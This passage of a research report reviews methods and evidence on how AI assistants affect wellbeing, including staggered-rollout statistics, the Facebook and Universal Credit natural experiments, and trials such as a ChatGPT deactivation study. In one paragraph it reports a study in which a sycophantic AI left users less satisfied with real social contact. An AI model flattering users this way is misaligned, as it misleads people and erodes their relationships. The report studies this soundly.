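The main outcome is curiosity, which the researchers measure by how much tedious work pupils will do to get an answer. Wellbeing is a secondary outcome, measured with the WHO-5, a set of five questions about how people have felt over the past two weeks. The researchers had no firm expectation about whether wellbeing would rise or fall. Curiosity might make pupils happier, but more time on screens might make them less happy.

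The trial works like a parallel cluster trial, although its registration describes a "staggered roll-out". The last survey was due in June, before the waiting schools received anything, so no school provides data from both before and after a later step. This makes the analysis simple and avoids the weighting problems of the constant-effect model, but it limits the trial to measuring about three months of exposure. In their analysis plan, Bartos, Cahlikova and colleagues accept that they cannot get clean estimates of long-term effects once the waiting schools have the tool.

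The trial can detect an effect on curiosity of 0.14 SD if 5% of the variance lies between schools, and 0.18 SD if 10% does. By the same calculation, it can detect an effect of about 0.12 SD on the WHO-5 if 2% of the variance in wellbeing lies between schools. According to the registration, the tool should improve curiosity "while not affecting their mental health", but a non-significant result would not show that mental health was unaffected, because the trial would probably miss a harm of 0.05 SD. The registry entry contains no results, and none appear to have been published elsewhere.

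Even a clear result would apply only to a supervised classroom tool used for at most an hour a week. Pupils in the waiting schools could use ChatGPT at home throughout the study. The researchers planned to ask both groups about their AI use, which should show how much it differed.

Estonia's AI Leap is much closer to the introduction of a general-purpose assistant. The programme gives upper-secondary students a version of ChatGPT adapted for learning and their teachers premium AI accounts. The share of teachers who had activated their accounts rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*.

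The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial within the programme. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes it as a 12-month trial with roughly 20,000 students, more than five times as many as in the Scio trial. Apolitical lists the outcomes as learning, motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation (the ability to plan and control one's own work). Some of these may be related to wellbeing, but the list does not include life satisfaction, mood, loneliness or depression. If the programme has a group without access, adding five wellbeing questions to a student survey could have produced the largest randomised estimate so far of an assistant's effect on teenagers' wellbeing, with little extra work.

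ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* reported that the first findings were due later in 2026. In November, OpenAI published a report on its work with schools, but it still had no results on learning. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of that report, instead gives figures from a survey of Estonian teachers. Of 828 respondents, 794 had used AI for their work, and the 723 who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. The results for the students' app were less favourable, with an average satisfaction of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents. OpenAI warns in its report that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. That recommendation should apply to the Estonian trial too, since OpenAI supplies the assistant and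 helps to evaluate it.

Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching* reports that the programme is expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year, which may leave less opportunity to add a waiting group. If the remaining schools join in stages, Estonia could still randomise the order and survey students' wellbeing before each group starts.

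## What can be learned when nobody randomised the order of the rollout?

AI assistants are usually introduced outside trials. A company opens its product in one country before another, or a ministry buys licences for some schools first. When the order isn't random, researchers have to make an assumption about how each place would have changed without the assistant.

The simplest case has two places and two periods. Suppose a company opens an assistant to Denmark in January and to Portugal a year later. During that year, average life satisfaction goes from 7.5 to 7.6 in Denmark and from 6.5 to 6.7 in Portugal. Difference-in-differences subtracts Portugal's change from Denmark's, which gives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. If Denmark's average had risen as much as Portugal's, it would have reached 7.7, so the assistant seems to have lowered Danish life satisfaction by 0.1 points.

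This conclusion depends on parallel trends, the assumption that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The countries can still differ in level, as they do here by a full point. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call the assumption "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe Denmark in that year without the assistant.

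A company's choice of launch markets can easily violate the assumption that, without the assistant, wellbeing would have followed parallel trends in the launch markets and elsewhere. Suppose the company starts with countries that are rich, young, English-speaking and lightly regulated. Households in rich countries own more shares, so a stock market crash may worry them more. If young people's mood is declining everywhere, average mood will decline faster where more people are young. English-speaking countries share much of their news and social media, and lightly regulated countries may also let in new gambling apps. If life satisfaction would have fallen by 0.05 points a year in the launch markets and risen by 0.05 elsewhere, an assistant with no effect would appear to lower it by 0.10 points in the first year and 0.30 by the third.

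Whether two trends are parallel also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose 20% of people in the launch country and 10% in the waiting country are depressed, and a recession raises both figures by a tenth, to 22% and 11%. The trends are parallel in proportional terms, but a difference-in-differences analysis in percentage points would wrongly count the launch country's extra one-point rise as an effect of the assistant. Dean Eckles discusses this problem in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, and argues that a comparison is more credible when the two groups start at a similar level.

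### What changes with many start dates

With more places and more launch dates, researchers long relied on a two-way fixed-effects regression. Like the Hussey–Hughes model, it assumes that each place has its own baseline, that each period shifts all places equally, and that the assistant has the same effect everywhere and at all times. Goodman-Bacon, in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that the estimated effect is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups in two periods. Some of these comparisons use places that already have the assistant as controls for places that are just getting it, a practice that CRAN's software guide *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time* labels "bad".

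An example shows why. Suppose nothing else affects life satisfaction, and an assistant lowers it by 0.1 points in its first year and by 0.3 in its second (bold means the country has the assistant):

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 7.0 | **6.9** | **6.7** |
| Country B | 7.0 | 7.0 | **6.9** |
| Country C | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If researchers have data only for countries A and B, the regression averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, A falls by 0.1 while B is still waiting for the assistant, so the comparison correctly gives −0.1. From year 2 to year 3, B falls by 0.1 when it gets the assistant, but A falls by 0.2 because the harm there is growing. Using A as the control gives +0.1, as if the assistant had made people in B happier. The two comparisons have equal weight, so the regression estimates an effect of zero.

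Adding country C helps, but the regression then gives −0.10, while the average of the three true effects is −0.17. It gives no weight at all to A's second year, when the harm was greatest. (The constant-effect model has a similar weakness in stepped-wedge trials.)

Callaway and Sant'Anna's repair has three steps:

1. Sort the places into cohorts by start date, so that A and B are each a cohort here.
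2. For each cohort and each period after its start, calculate the change since the last period before the start. Subtract the change over the same span in places that are still waiting.
3. Average the results in whatever way answers the question.

For A in year 2, the second step gives −0.1 − 0 = −0.1. In year 3 it gives −0.3 for A and −0.1 for B, both measured against C. Averaging by exposure time shows a harm of 0.1 in the first year of exposure and 0.3 in the second. Averaging by cohort would show whether places that started early responded differently, and averaging by calendar time whether the effect changed from year to year. Without country C, nobody could estimate either effect in year 3, because no place would still be waiting for the rollout.

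The method can also give more weight to waiting places that resemble a cohort in traits such as age and income. Parallel trends then need to hold only among similar places. The method accounts for effects that change, but it still doesn't correct for a company picking places with different trends. When Callaway and Sant'Anna applied it to US minimum wages and teenage employment, their test gave evidence against parallel trends even after they adjusted for differences between areas.

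### What a flat line before the launch can show

Researchers usually use an event-study plot to check whether places were on parallel trends before the launch. They set every launch date to time zero and plot the gap between launched and waiting places in each period, relative to the gap in the last period before the launch. If the trends were parallel, the points before zero should lie close to a flat line. A slope there suggests that the places were already on different trends.

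A flat line before the launch doesn't rule out a difference in trends large enough to bias the estimate. Suppose wellbeing in launch countries drifts down by 0.02 points a year relative to the others. Three years before the launch, the plot would show a gap of 0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from noise if the margin of error is 0.10. Three years after the launch, the same drift would look like a harm of 0.06 points caused by the assistant. A flat line also doesn't rule out other changes that coincide with the launch. A company may enter a country just as the government relaxes its rules on technology, and other new products may arrive in the same month.

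If the start dates are as good as random, researchers can estimate effects more precisely than with difference-in-differences. In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2021) take the gap in scores after the launch between the group that gets the assistant and the group that does not, and subtract β times the gap before the launch. Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, and a plain comparison after the launch sets it to 0. With random dates the earlier gap is zero on average, so every β gives the right answer on average, and analysts can choose the one with the lowest variance. If scores have the same variance in both periods and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the best β is 0.5, which reduces the variance of the estimate by a quarter compared with either 0 or 1.

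The gain in precision can be much larger. In a randomised rollout of training for Chicago police officers, Roth and Sant'Anna's method gave standard errors 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than Callaway and Sant'Anna's. Roth and Sant'Anna could rule out a fall in complaints of more than 13%, while the earlier analysis could rule out only falls of more than 33%.

Roth and Sant'Anna's method assumes that rollout timing is random. A stepped-wedge trial meets this condition by design, but a company's launch schedule usually doesn't. Suppose the wellbeing gap between Denmark and Portugal was 1.0 before the launch and 0.9 after it. A β of 0.5 subtracts only half of the earlier gap, which gives 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so half of the lasting difference between the countries stays in the estimate. Roth and Sant'Anna suggest that random timing may be more believable if researchers include only places that eventually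 got the intervention, which for an assistant would mean leaving out countries the company never entered.

### Facebook's spread across US colleges

The nearest precedent for studying an assistant in this way is *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), which used Facebook's early rollout to estimate the site's effect on students. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted one college after another before opening to the general public in September 2006. Until then, students could join only with an email address from an admitted college.

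They found the dates when Facebook launched at 775 colleges, many from archived copies of its front page, which listed the newest member colleges. They took their outcomes from the National College Health Assessment, a survey with more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008, and combined its questions on recent symptoms and on treatment for depression into one index of poor mental health. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owners revealed only the semester in which each college got Facebook. This sorted the colleges into four groups, which got Facebook between spring 2004 and autumn 2005.

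Facebook's arrival raised the index by 0.085 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers estimate that this corresponds to an extra 2% of students with depression, on top of a baseline of 25%, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the estimate is an average across all students at a college. About 85% of students at colleges with access to Facebook had a profile by September 2005, so if Facebook affected only its users, the average effect on them was about 0.10 SD.

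As a check, the researchers allowed each of the four groups its own straight-line trend, and the estimate was 0.077 SD. The event-study plot showed no clear drift before the launches. After the launches, the two-way fixed-effects estimates stayed fairly flat, while the methods that avoid already-treated controls showed growing harm, much as in the example of countries A and B. These methods could follow the effect for only two semesters, because after that no untreated colleges remained for comparison.

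Another check compared students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, first-year students at Harvard had had access to Facebook for one full semester, and final-year students for more than three. Students with longer exposure reported worse mental health, after adjustment for age and year of study. This comparison doesn't require parallel trends across colleges, but it assumes that the usual differences between first-year and final-year students would have stayed the same without Facebook.

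It is also unlikely that Facebook merely made students more willing to admit to problems they already had. The researchers found no change in how many students skipped the mental health questions, and no effect on reports of eating disorders, which also carry a stigma.

Eckles considers the study of Facebook's college rollout better than most work on social media but is not convinced by the result. Facebook chose its order strategically, starting with elite universities and moving quickly wherever it heard of a possible competitor. Students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last group, and the gap was about as large as the estimated effect. These two groups also supply much of the useful data, since their launches were furthest apart. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040) and is no longer statistically significant.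 It also loses significance without the last group. The study therefore relies on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health at places like Harvard and Duke would have followed the same trend as at community colleges.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too small, because its students had Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable to it. Eckles answered that if those students were already at higher risk, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would otherwise have followed the same trend as other students'. Both sides agree that the drop from 0.085 to 0.059 could be chance. In the comments, Eckles adds that the confidence intervals in the event-study plot are wide enough to be consistent with substantial drift before the launches.

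The reply explains well why the estimate might shrink, but it doesn't show that the first group was on the same trend as the last. The comparison within colleges is a better answer to Eckles, who acknowledges but does not examine it. The evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that early Facebook did some harm, but the estimated size of 0.085 SD is quite uncertain.

The result cannot be transferred to AI assistants. Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came mainly from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their classmates, which an assistant does not obviously encourage.

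The method also suited early Facebook better than it suits an assistant. Students at colleges still waiting for Facebook could not join, and they had few close substitutes. Once Facebook opened at a college, most students joined quickly, so the survey captured effects on whole groups of friends. An assistant that anyone can download has none of these advantages. Suppose 40% of people use an assistant where it has launched, while 25% use a rival product where it has not. An effect of 0.10 SD per user would produce a difference of only 0.015 SD between the two sets of places, compared with 0.085 SD at the colleges.

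### Universal Credit and mental health

Universal Credit, a British welfare reform, provides a parallel from public health. It replaced six benefits for working-age people with one monthly payment. The government introduced it area by area between 2013 and 2018. New claimants had to wait at least five weeks for their first payment and faced stricter rules on looking for work.

Baxter, Tindall and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of the Universal Credit welfare reform on well-being*, analysed 245,658 survey responses from low-income households. Life satisfaction in these households fell by 0.06 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10) relative to areas still waiting for the reform. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested a benefit, because average life satisfaction was about 0.1 points higher after the reform.

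Only 9.4% of the people surveyed after the reform said they received Universal Credit, so Baxter and colleagues divided the effect by this share and estimated a fall of 0.66 points per claimant. This assumes that the reform affected only the people who reported receiving the benefit. If it also made some claimants' partners unhappier, or if some claimants did not report their benefits, the true effect per claimant would be smaller.

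Amo-Agyei, Munford and colleagues (2026), in *The health and economic costs of welfare reform*, applied Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to medical records from 32,844 small areas of England. After the reform, diagnosed depression rose by 0.096 SD, antidepressant prescribing by 0.059 SD and hospital use for mental health by 0.034 SD. A two-way fixed-effects regression gave smaller estimates, as expected if the harm grew over time and the regression used areas that already had the reform as controls.

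The 0.096 SD is not comparable to the similar-looking Facebook estimate, because Amo-Agyei and colleagues used the spread between areas, which is much narrower than the spread between students that Braghieri and colleagues used. One SD between areas is 2.66 percentage points of diagnosed depression, so the rise was about 0.26 percentage points on an average of 7.4%. That is still roughly 114,000 extra cases a year.

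Amo-Agyei and colleagues counted a small area as exposed from the year someone there first claimed Universal Credit. This is a weakness because people often had to claim it after losing a job or moving house, so areas in trouble may have counted as exposed earlier. The researchers repeated the analysis for whole districts, whose start dates the government had set, and found a rise in depression of 0.128 SD. The main result therefore does not seem to come from how they dated exposure.

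Two studies of the same long-running household survey both linked Universal Credit to worse mental health, but their estimates of the effect differ in size. Marimpi, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating population mental health effects of the rollout of Universal Credit*, found that scores on the mental health scale of the SF-12, a health questionnaire, fell by 0.70 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.24). *The impact of universal credit on mental, physical, and financial well-being* (2026) reports a fall of 2.19 points (0.59 to 3.79) on the same scale. The later study seems to measure the effect of a person's own move to Universal Credit. If so, some of the fall may come from whatever led people to move, such as losing a job.

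An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Brewer, Dang and Tominey (2024), in *Universal Credit*, compared mental health during unemployment under the new and old benefit systems. It was 0.08 SD worse under the new system for single adults and 0.14 SD worse for lone parents, but 0.25 SD better for couples with children. That last result is less certain because almost all areas admitted couples with children at the same time, leaving few areas as controls.

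All of these studies rely on the rollout order being unrelated to trends in mental health. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister Damian Hinds (2017) said that the order was meant to create "a fair and even distribution across the country". Officials told Baxter and colleagues that the order was set for administrative reasons. Brewer and colleagues tested whether residents' health, employment, ethnicity or marital status in the 2011 census predicted a district's start date, and found that none did.

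These arguments are fairly convincing, but less so than a lottery would be. Brewer and colleagues also say that the rollout began in the North, and Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that no formal account of the order exists. A census describes districts at one moment, so it cannot show whether they were changing in the same way. Trends before the reform are more direct evidence. Amo-Agyei and colleagues found them similar, while Baxter and colleagues found some differences that largely disappeared after adjustment.

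A government rollout of an assistant, with dates set by administrators, would be a better natural experiment than a company's launch. Administrators may not care which areas have younger residents or more interest in technology, while a company has commercial reasons to care. But many people could already be using an assistant before the programme reached their area, which was not possible with Universal Credit.

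### Natural experiments with assistants

Assistants have also become available or unavailable for reasons unrelated to how people felt. These events avoid some of the selection in a company's launch plan, but most are poorly suited to measuring wellbeing.

Differences in availability between countries last longest but are the hardest to interpret. Countries may lack an assistant because of sanctions, censorship or war, all of which can affect wellbeing directly. If two countries get it a few weeks apart, a yearly survey will contain no period in which only one of them had it.

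Italy's suspension of ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 is a cleaner case. It followed an order from the country's data protection authority in a dispute over privacy, so the timing had nothing to do with Italians' mood, and researchers could use neighbouring countries as controls. However, the effect on the national average was probably tiny. If 5% of Italian adults were using ChatGPT and losing it changed their life satisfaction by 0.2 points, the average would have moved by 0.01 points. If researchers had surveyed 2,000 Italians before the suspension and another 2,000 during it, their estimate of the change would have a margin of error of about 0.12 points, even with perfect data from the other countries.

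Italy is also only one country, so a permutation test comparing its change with the changes in 20 others could not give a P-value below 1/21, or about 0.05. Some Italians probably got round the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Losing a familiar tool for four weeks may also affect people differently from first getting it.

Outages are even shorter, but their timing is close to random. An outage at ten in the morning in London happens at two in the morning in California, where few people would notice. Researchers who asked people about their mood several times a day could compare the difference in mood between the two places during the outage with the difference at the same hours on other days. This would show how losing an assistant for a morning affects mood, but not whether using one for a year makes people lonelier.

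Age limits allow a different comparison. If an assistant is open only to adults, people who have just turned 18 have access and people a few months younger do not, but the two groups are otherwise similar. Turning 18 also brings other rights, such as buying alcohol in many countries. To account for these, researchers could measure how much wellbeing changed at 18 before the assistant existed and subtract that change. The comparison would still fail if many teenagers gave a false age, and its results would apply only to people close to their eighteenth birthday.

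Free national subscriptions most closely resemble the policy a government would be deciding on, because they cover many people and can last for years. But a country that buys them may be unusually enthusiastic about technology, so its wellbeing might have changed differently from its neighbours' even without the subscriptions. If everybody already has access to a free version, the comparison also measures only what the paid version adds. The assistant itself could then have a large effect on wellbeing, good or bad, even if the subscription had none.

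## What have experiments on individual users found about wellbeing?

Experiments on individual users suggest that a general-purpose assistant has at most a small effect on loneliness over a few weeks, and they have found no clear effect on mood or broader wellbeing. Some apps designed to improve mental health have produced larger benefits, mostly among people who were looking for help. All of these experiments randomised individuals rather than towns or schools, so they miss effects on users' friends and colleagues. But they show roughly what size of effect per user a population trial should be able to detect.

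### Two weeks without an assistant

The most informative experiment took assistants away from people who already used them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The control group took a one-day break, rather than none, because the researchers hoped this would make people less likely to drop out or to answer according to what they thought the study was about.

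Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group without assistants than in the control group (P = 0.03). That P-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. People without assistants also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Two weeks after the experiment ended, 442 people answered another survey, and the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD (about 0.03 to 0.30).

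Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. In the later survey, the people who had stopped for two weeks scored 0.08 SD better on emotional state (interval about −0.07 to 0.22) and 0.07 SD better on broader wellbeing (about −0.06 to 0.19). The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect on mood as large as the effect on loneliness. They also felt more competent and more autonomous (0.18 SD each), although neither difference had been significant when the two weeks ended.

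About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants take over small requests that people used to make of each other, such as asking a relative for a recipe. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement and about as many described little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from an AI.

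The study estimated an effect on loneliness of 0.10 SD, but the evidence for an effect is only suggestive. Given the study's margin of error, an estimate below about 0.09 SD would not have been significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, only about one in five repetitions of the experiment would give a significant result, and each of those would overstate the effect by at least 75%. The study's estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

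Dropout also differed between the groups. In the two-week group, where people could earn $80 for complying, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, who could earn $5.71. Suppose the larger payment kept some people in the study whose loneliness would have fallen by 0.5 SD more than everyone else's anyway. They would make up about 12 of every 86 people who finished in the two-week group, which would create a difference of 0.07 SD even if AI had no effect. But 0.5 SD is a large difference to assume, and an analysis that reweighted the answers to account for dropout gave similar results, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

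Expectations are harder to dismiss, because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. At the later survey, the two-week group said they were spending much less time on AI than the control group did (0.43 SD). The ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Those records are noisy and leave out other assistants, but people may also have exaggerated how much they had changed. (OpenAI paid for the participants' compensation through a research grant but had no role in the study, and the result hardly flatters its product.)

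The participants were also not typical of a town's residents. They had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to stop using it for $40 a week. The usage requirement excludes light users, and the payment condition excludes the people who value their assistant most, perhaps because they need it for work or rely on it for company.

Removing an assistant also doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect to introducing one. Suppose a woman who used to ask her brother about her tax forms now asks ChatGPT. During the experiment she rings him instead, and because they haven't spoken for months, the call cheers her up more than their regular calls used to. She may also put off difficult tasks until she has her assistant back. In both cases the experiment would overstate the harm the assistant does in ordinary life. But two weeks may be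 too short to revive friendships that faded over two years, in which case the experiment would understate the harm.

### Asking people to use an assistant

Other researchers have assigned people to use an assistant in different ways. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups.

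On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised less with other people. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused them.

The differences between the groups were small. People who used voice were less lonely at the end than people who typed, by 0.04 for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the expressive one. People who discussed personal topics were 0.03 lonelier than people who chose their own topics. If these figures are points on the study's 1-to-4 loneliness scale, the largest difference is about 0.05 SD, based on the SD of 0.77 at the start.

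Even these comparisons depend on more than random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person talked to ChatGPT. The assigned mode affected that time, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for it can therefore mean comparing different kinds of people, such as unusually talkative text users with average voice users.

Heavier users ended the study lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Nearly half of the participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so another five minutes a day was probably a minor change for them.

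The UK AI Security Institute ran a larger experiment on personal advice, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

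By then, about 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Immediately after the conversation, their wellbeing was 0.09 lower than the control group's (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower) on a score combining ten questionnaires. Scores of this kind normally have an SD close to 1. At the second survey, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Between 6% and 8% of each group had developed noticeably more symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between groups.

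The narrow interval makes this good evidence that one conversation about a problem has no lasting advantage over one about a hobby. It provides little evidence about the effect of having an assistant, because both groups talked to one. People who followed the advice felt better afterwards, but so did people in the control group who followed advice about their hobbies. The people in both groups who followed advice may have been more ready to make changes in their lives.

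UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. If that is right, an assistant could make people lonelier simply by replacing conversations with other people that would have helped.

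How the assistant behaves may also matter. In a three-week study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. By the end, they were nearly as likely to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) randomised how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users over 20 daily sessions. Zhao and colleagues cite both experiments as finding little change in broader psychological wellbeing.

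Feelings about AI seem to change faster than wellbeing. Hernandez, Ershadi and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, encouraged 89 people to use assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while another 60 used AI as usual. The share of the first group who felt attached to AI rose by 33 percentage points. A survey that measures only attachment or trust could therefore show a large change while wellbeing stays the same.

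### Apps built to improve wellbeing

Apps designed for mental health have larger effects in some trials. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use it at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. By week six, positive mood was 0.33 SD higher in the app group (about 0.12 to 0.54). Depression, anxiety, stress and negative mood did not change significantly.

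Loneliness fell in both groups as the semester went on, probably because students were making friends, but it fell faster with the app.

The evidence for Flourish is weaker than its list of benefits suggests. The six main outcomes that improved significantly over time had P-values between 0.020 and 0.047, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third holds shares in it.

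*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) describes a more convincing trial in Mexico. The trial randomly assigned 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress to receive an app called Mindsurf immediately or after six months. The app's chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. Over the six months, the app improved mental health by an average of 0.29 SD. It also reduced feelings of isolation by about 0.2 SD. Among the women with the app, 50% had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting for it.

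These benefits lasted even though most women soon stopped using the app. The share using it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% by the eighth and about 10% by the end. In a second lottery, the researchers gave some women access for six months instead of three, which increased use by 39% but produced no further benefit. Angelucci and colleagues think the women learned habits early on, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines, and kept them up without the app. With only usage records, the app would have looked like a failure. Experts had predicted an improvement of 0.12 or 0.13 SD, less than half of what the trial found at one and two months.

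The longest trial found no benefit. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on this experiment, which Norell and colleagues ran with 400 new and expectant mothers from ethnic minorities in the US. Half received Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about maternal health, and the other half joined a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, depression scores on the PHQ-9 were 0.23 points lower with Rosie (95% confidence interval 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher), and anxiety scores were 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). The width of these intervals implies a standard deviation (SD) of about 4 points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD in either direction.

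Rosie could do little to lower depression scores because the typical participant began with a score of 3 out of 27. The Mexican trial, by contrast, admitted only women who were already in distress. The book club may also have improved the control group's mood, which a waiting list is unlikely to do.

Gallagher contrasts Rosie with Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers tested for four weeks on 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points among people who used Therabot, but also by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list.

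The benefits also depend on the outcome measured. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of depression and found an average improvement of 0.40 SD. For anxiety, it combined eight studies and found an average improvement of only 0.03 SD, with a confidence interval that included zero.

These experiments don't show how a general-purpose assistant affects wellbeing. Mindsurf's chatbot discusses only mental health and directs people to exercises, and Flourish encourages them to contact friends. ChatGPT helps most of its users with practical tasks and may reduce their need to contact anyone. The participants also differ from the general population. Angelucci and colleagues recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements about emotional wellbeing, and about one in 420 people who saw the advertisements joined the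 trial. A national rollout would also reach people who feel fine or have no interest in such an app.

### How large an effect per user should a trial expect?

In the table, a positive number means that people in the first group named fared better than those in the second.

| Study | Comparison | Length | Outcome | Effect in SD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No assistant or usual use | 2 weeks | Loneliness | +0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
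| Zhao and colleagues | No assistant or usual use | 2 weeks after the experiment | Broader wellbeing | +0.07 (−0.06 to 0.19) |
| Fang and colleagues | Neutral voice or text | 4 weeks | Loneliness | About +0.05 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat | 2–3 weeks after one conversation | Combined wellbeing | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish or waiting list | 6 weeks | Positive mood | +0.33 (0.12 to 0.54) |
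| Angelucci and colleagues | Mindsurf or waiting list | 6 months | Mental health | +0.29 |
| Norell and colleagues (in Gallagher) | Rosie or book club | 12 months | Depression | About +0.06 (−0.14 to 0.26) |

Only the deactivation experiment compares having a general-purpose assistant with not having one. Taken at face value, it suggests that regular use makes people lonelier by between almost nothing and 0.2 SD. For mood and broader wellbeing, its results are consistent with anything from a harm of about 0.2 SD to a benefit of just under 0.1 SD. The 0.3 SD improvement from Flourish and Mindsurf is probably close to the largest average benefit one could hope for, and an ordinary assistant is unlikely to produce it among people who are not in distress.

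A reasonable plan would aim to detect an effect of 0.05 to 0.10 SD per user, in either direction. A trial planned for 0.3 SD would be far too small to detect effects of that size, because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. An individually randomised trial that needs 350 people to detect 0.3 SD needs about 3,150 to detect 0.1 SD and 12,600 to detect 0.05 SD. The average effect on a whole town would be smaller than the effect per user, since some residents would never use the assistant.

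A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes that highly emotional use is limited to a small group, so its effects may not be noticeable in averages across all users. If wellbeing fell by one SD for 2% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD.

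The experiments with general-purpose assistants lasted five weeks at most, so they would miss most effects that build up slowly. However, Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that how long people have had ChatGPT matters. The effect of stopping didn't depend on daily minutes of AI use, but it was larger for people who had had their accounts longer. If the published coefficient refers to one SD of account age, loneliness fell by about 0.10 SD among people with accounts of average age, by 0.21 SD among those one SD above the average, and hardly at all among those one SD below it. This would fit ChatGPT slowly displacing contact with other people. But nobody randomised when these people joined, and early adopters may already have differed from later ones, for instance by working from home more often.

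New adopters might therefore show no effect in a year-long trial even if the assistant would make them lonelier after two or three years.

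## What if people still waiting already use an assistant, or are affected by those who do?

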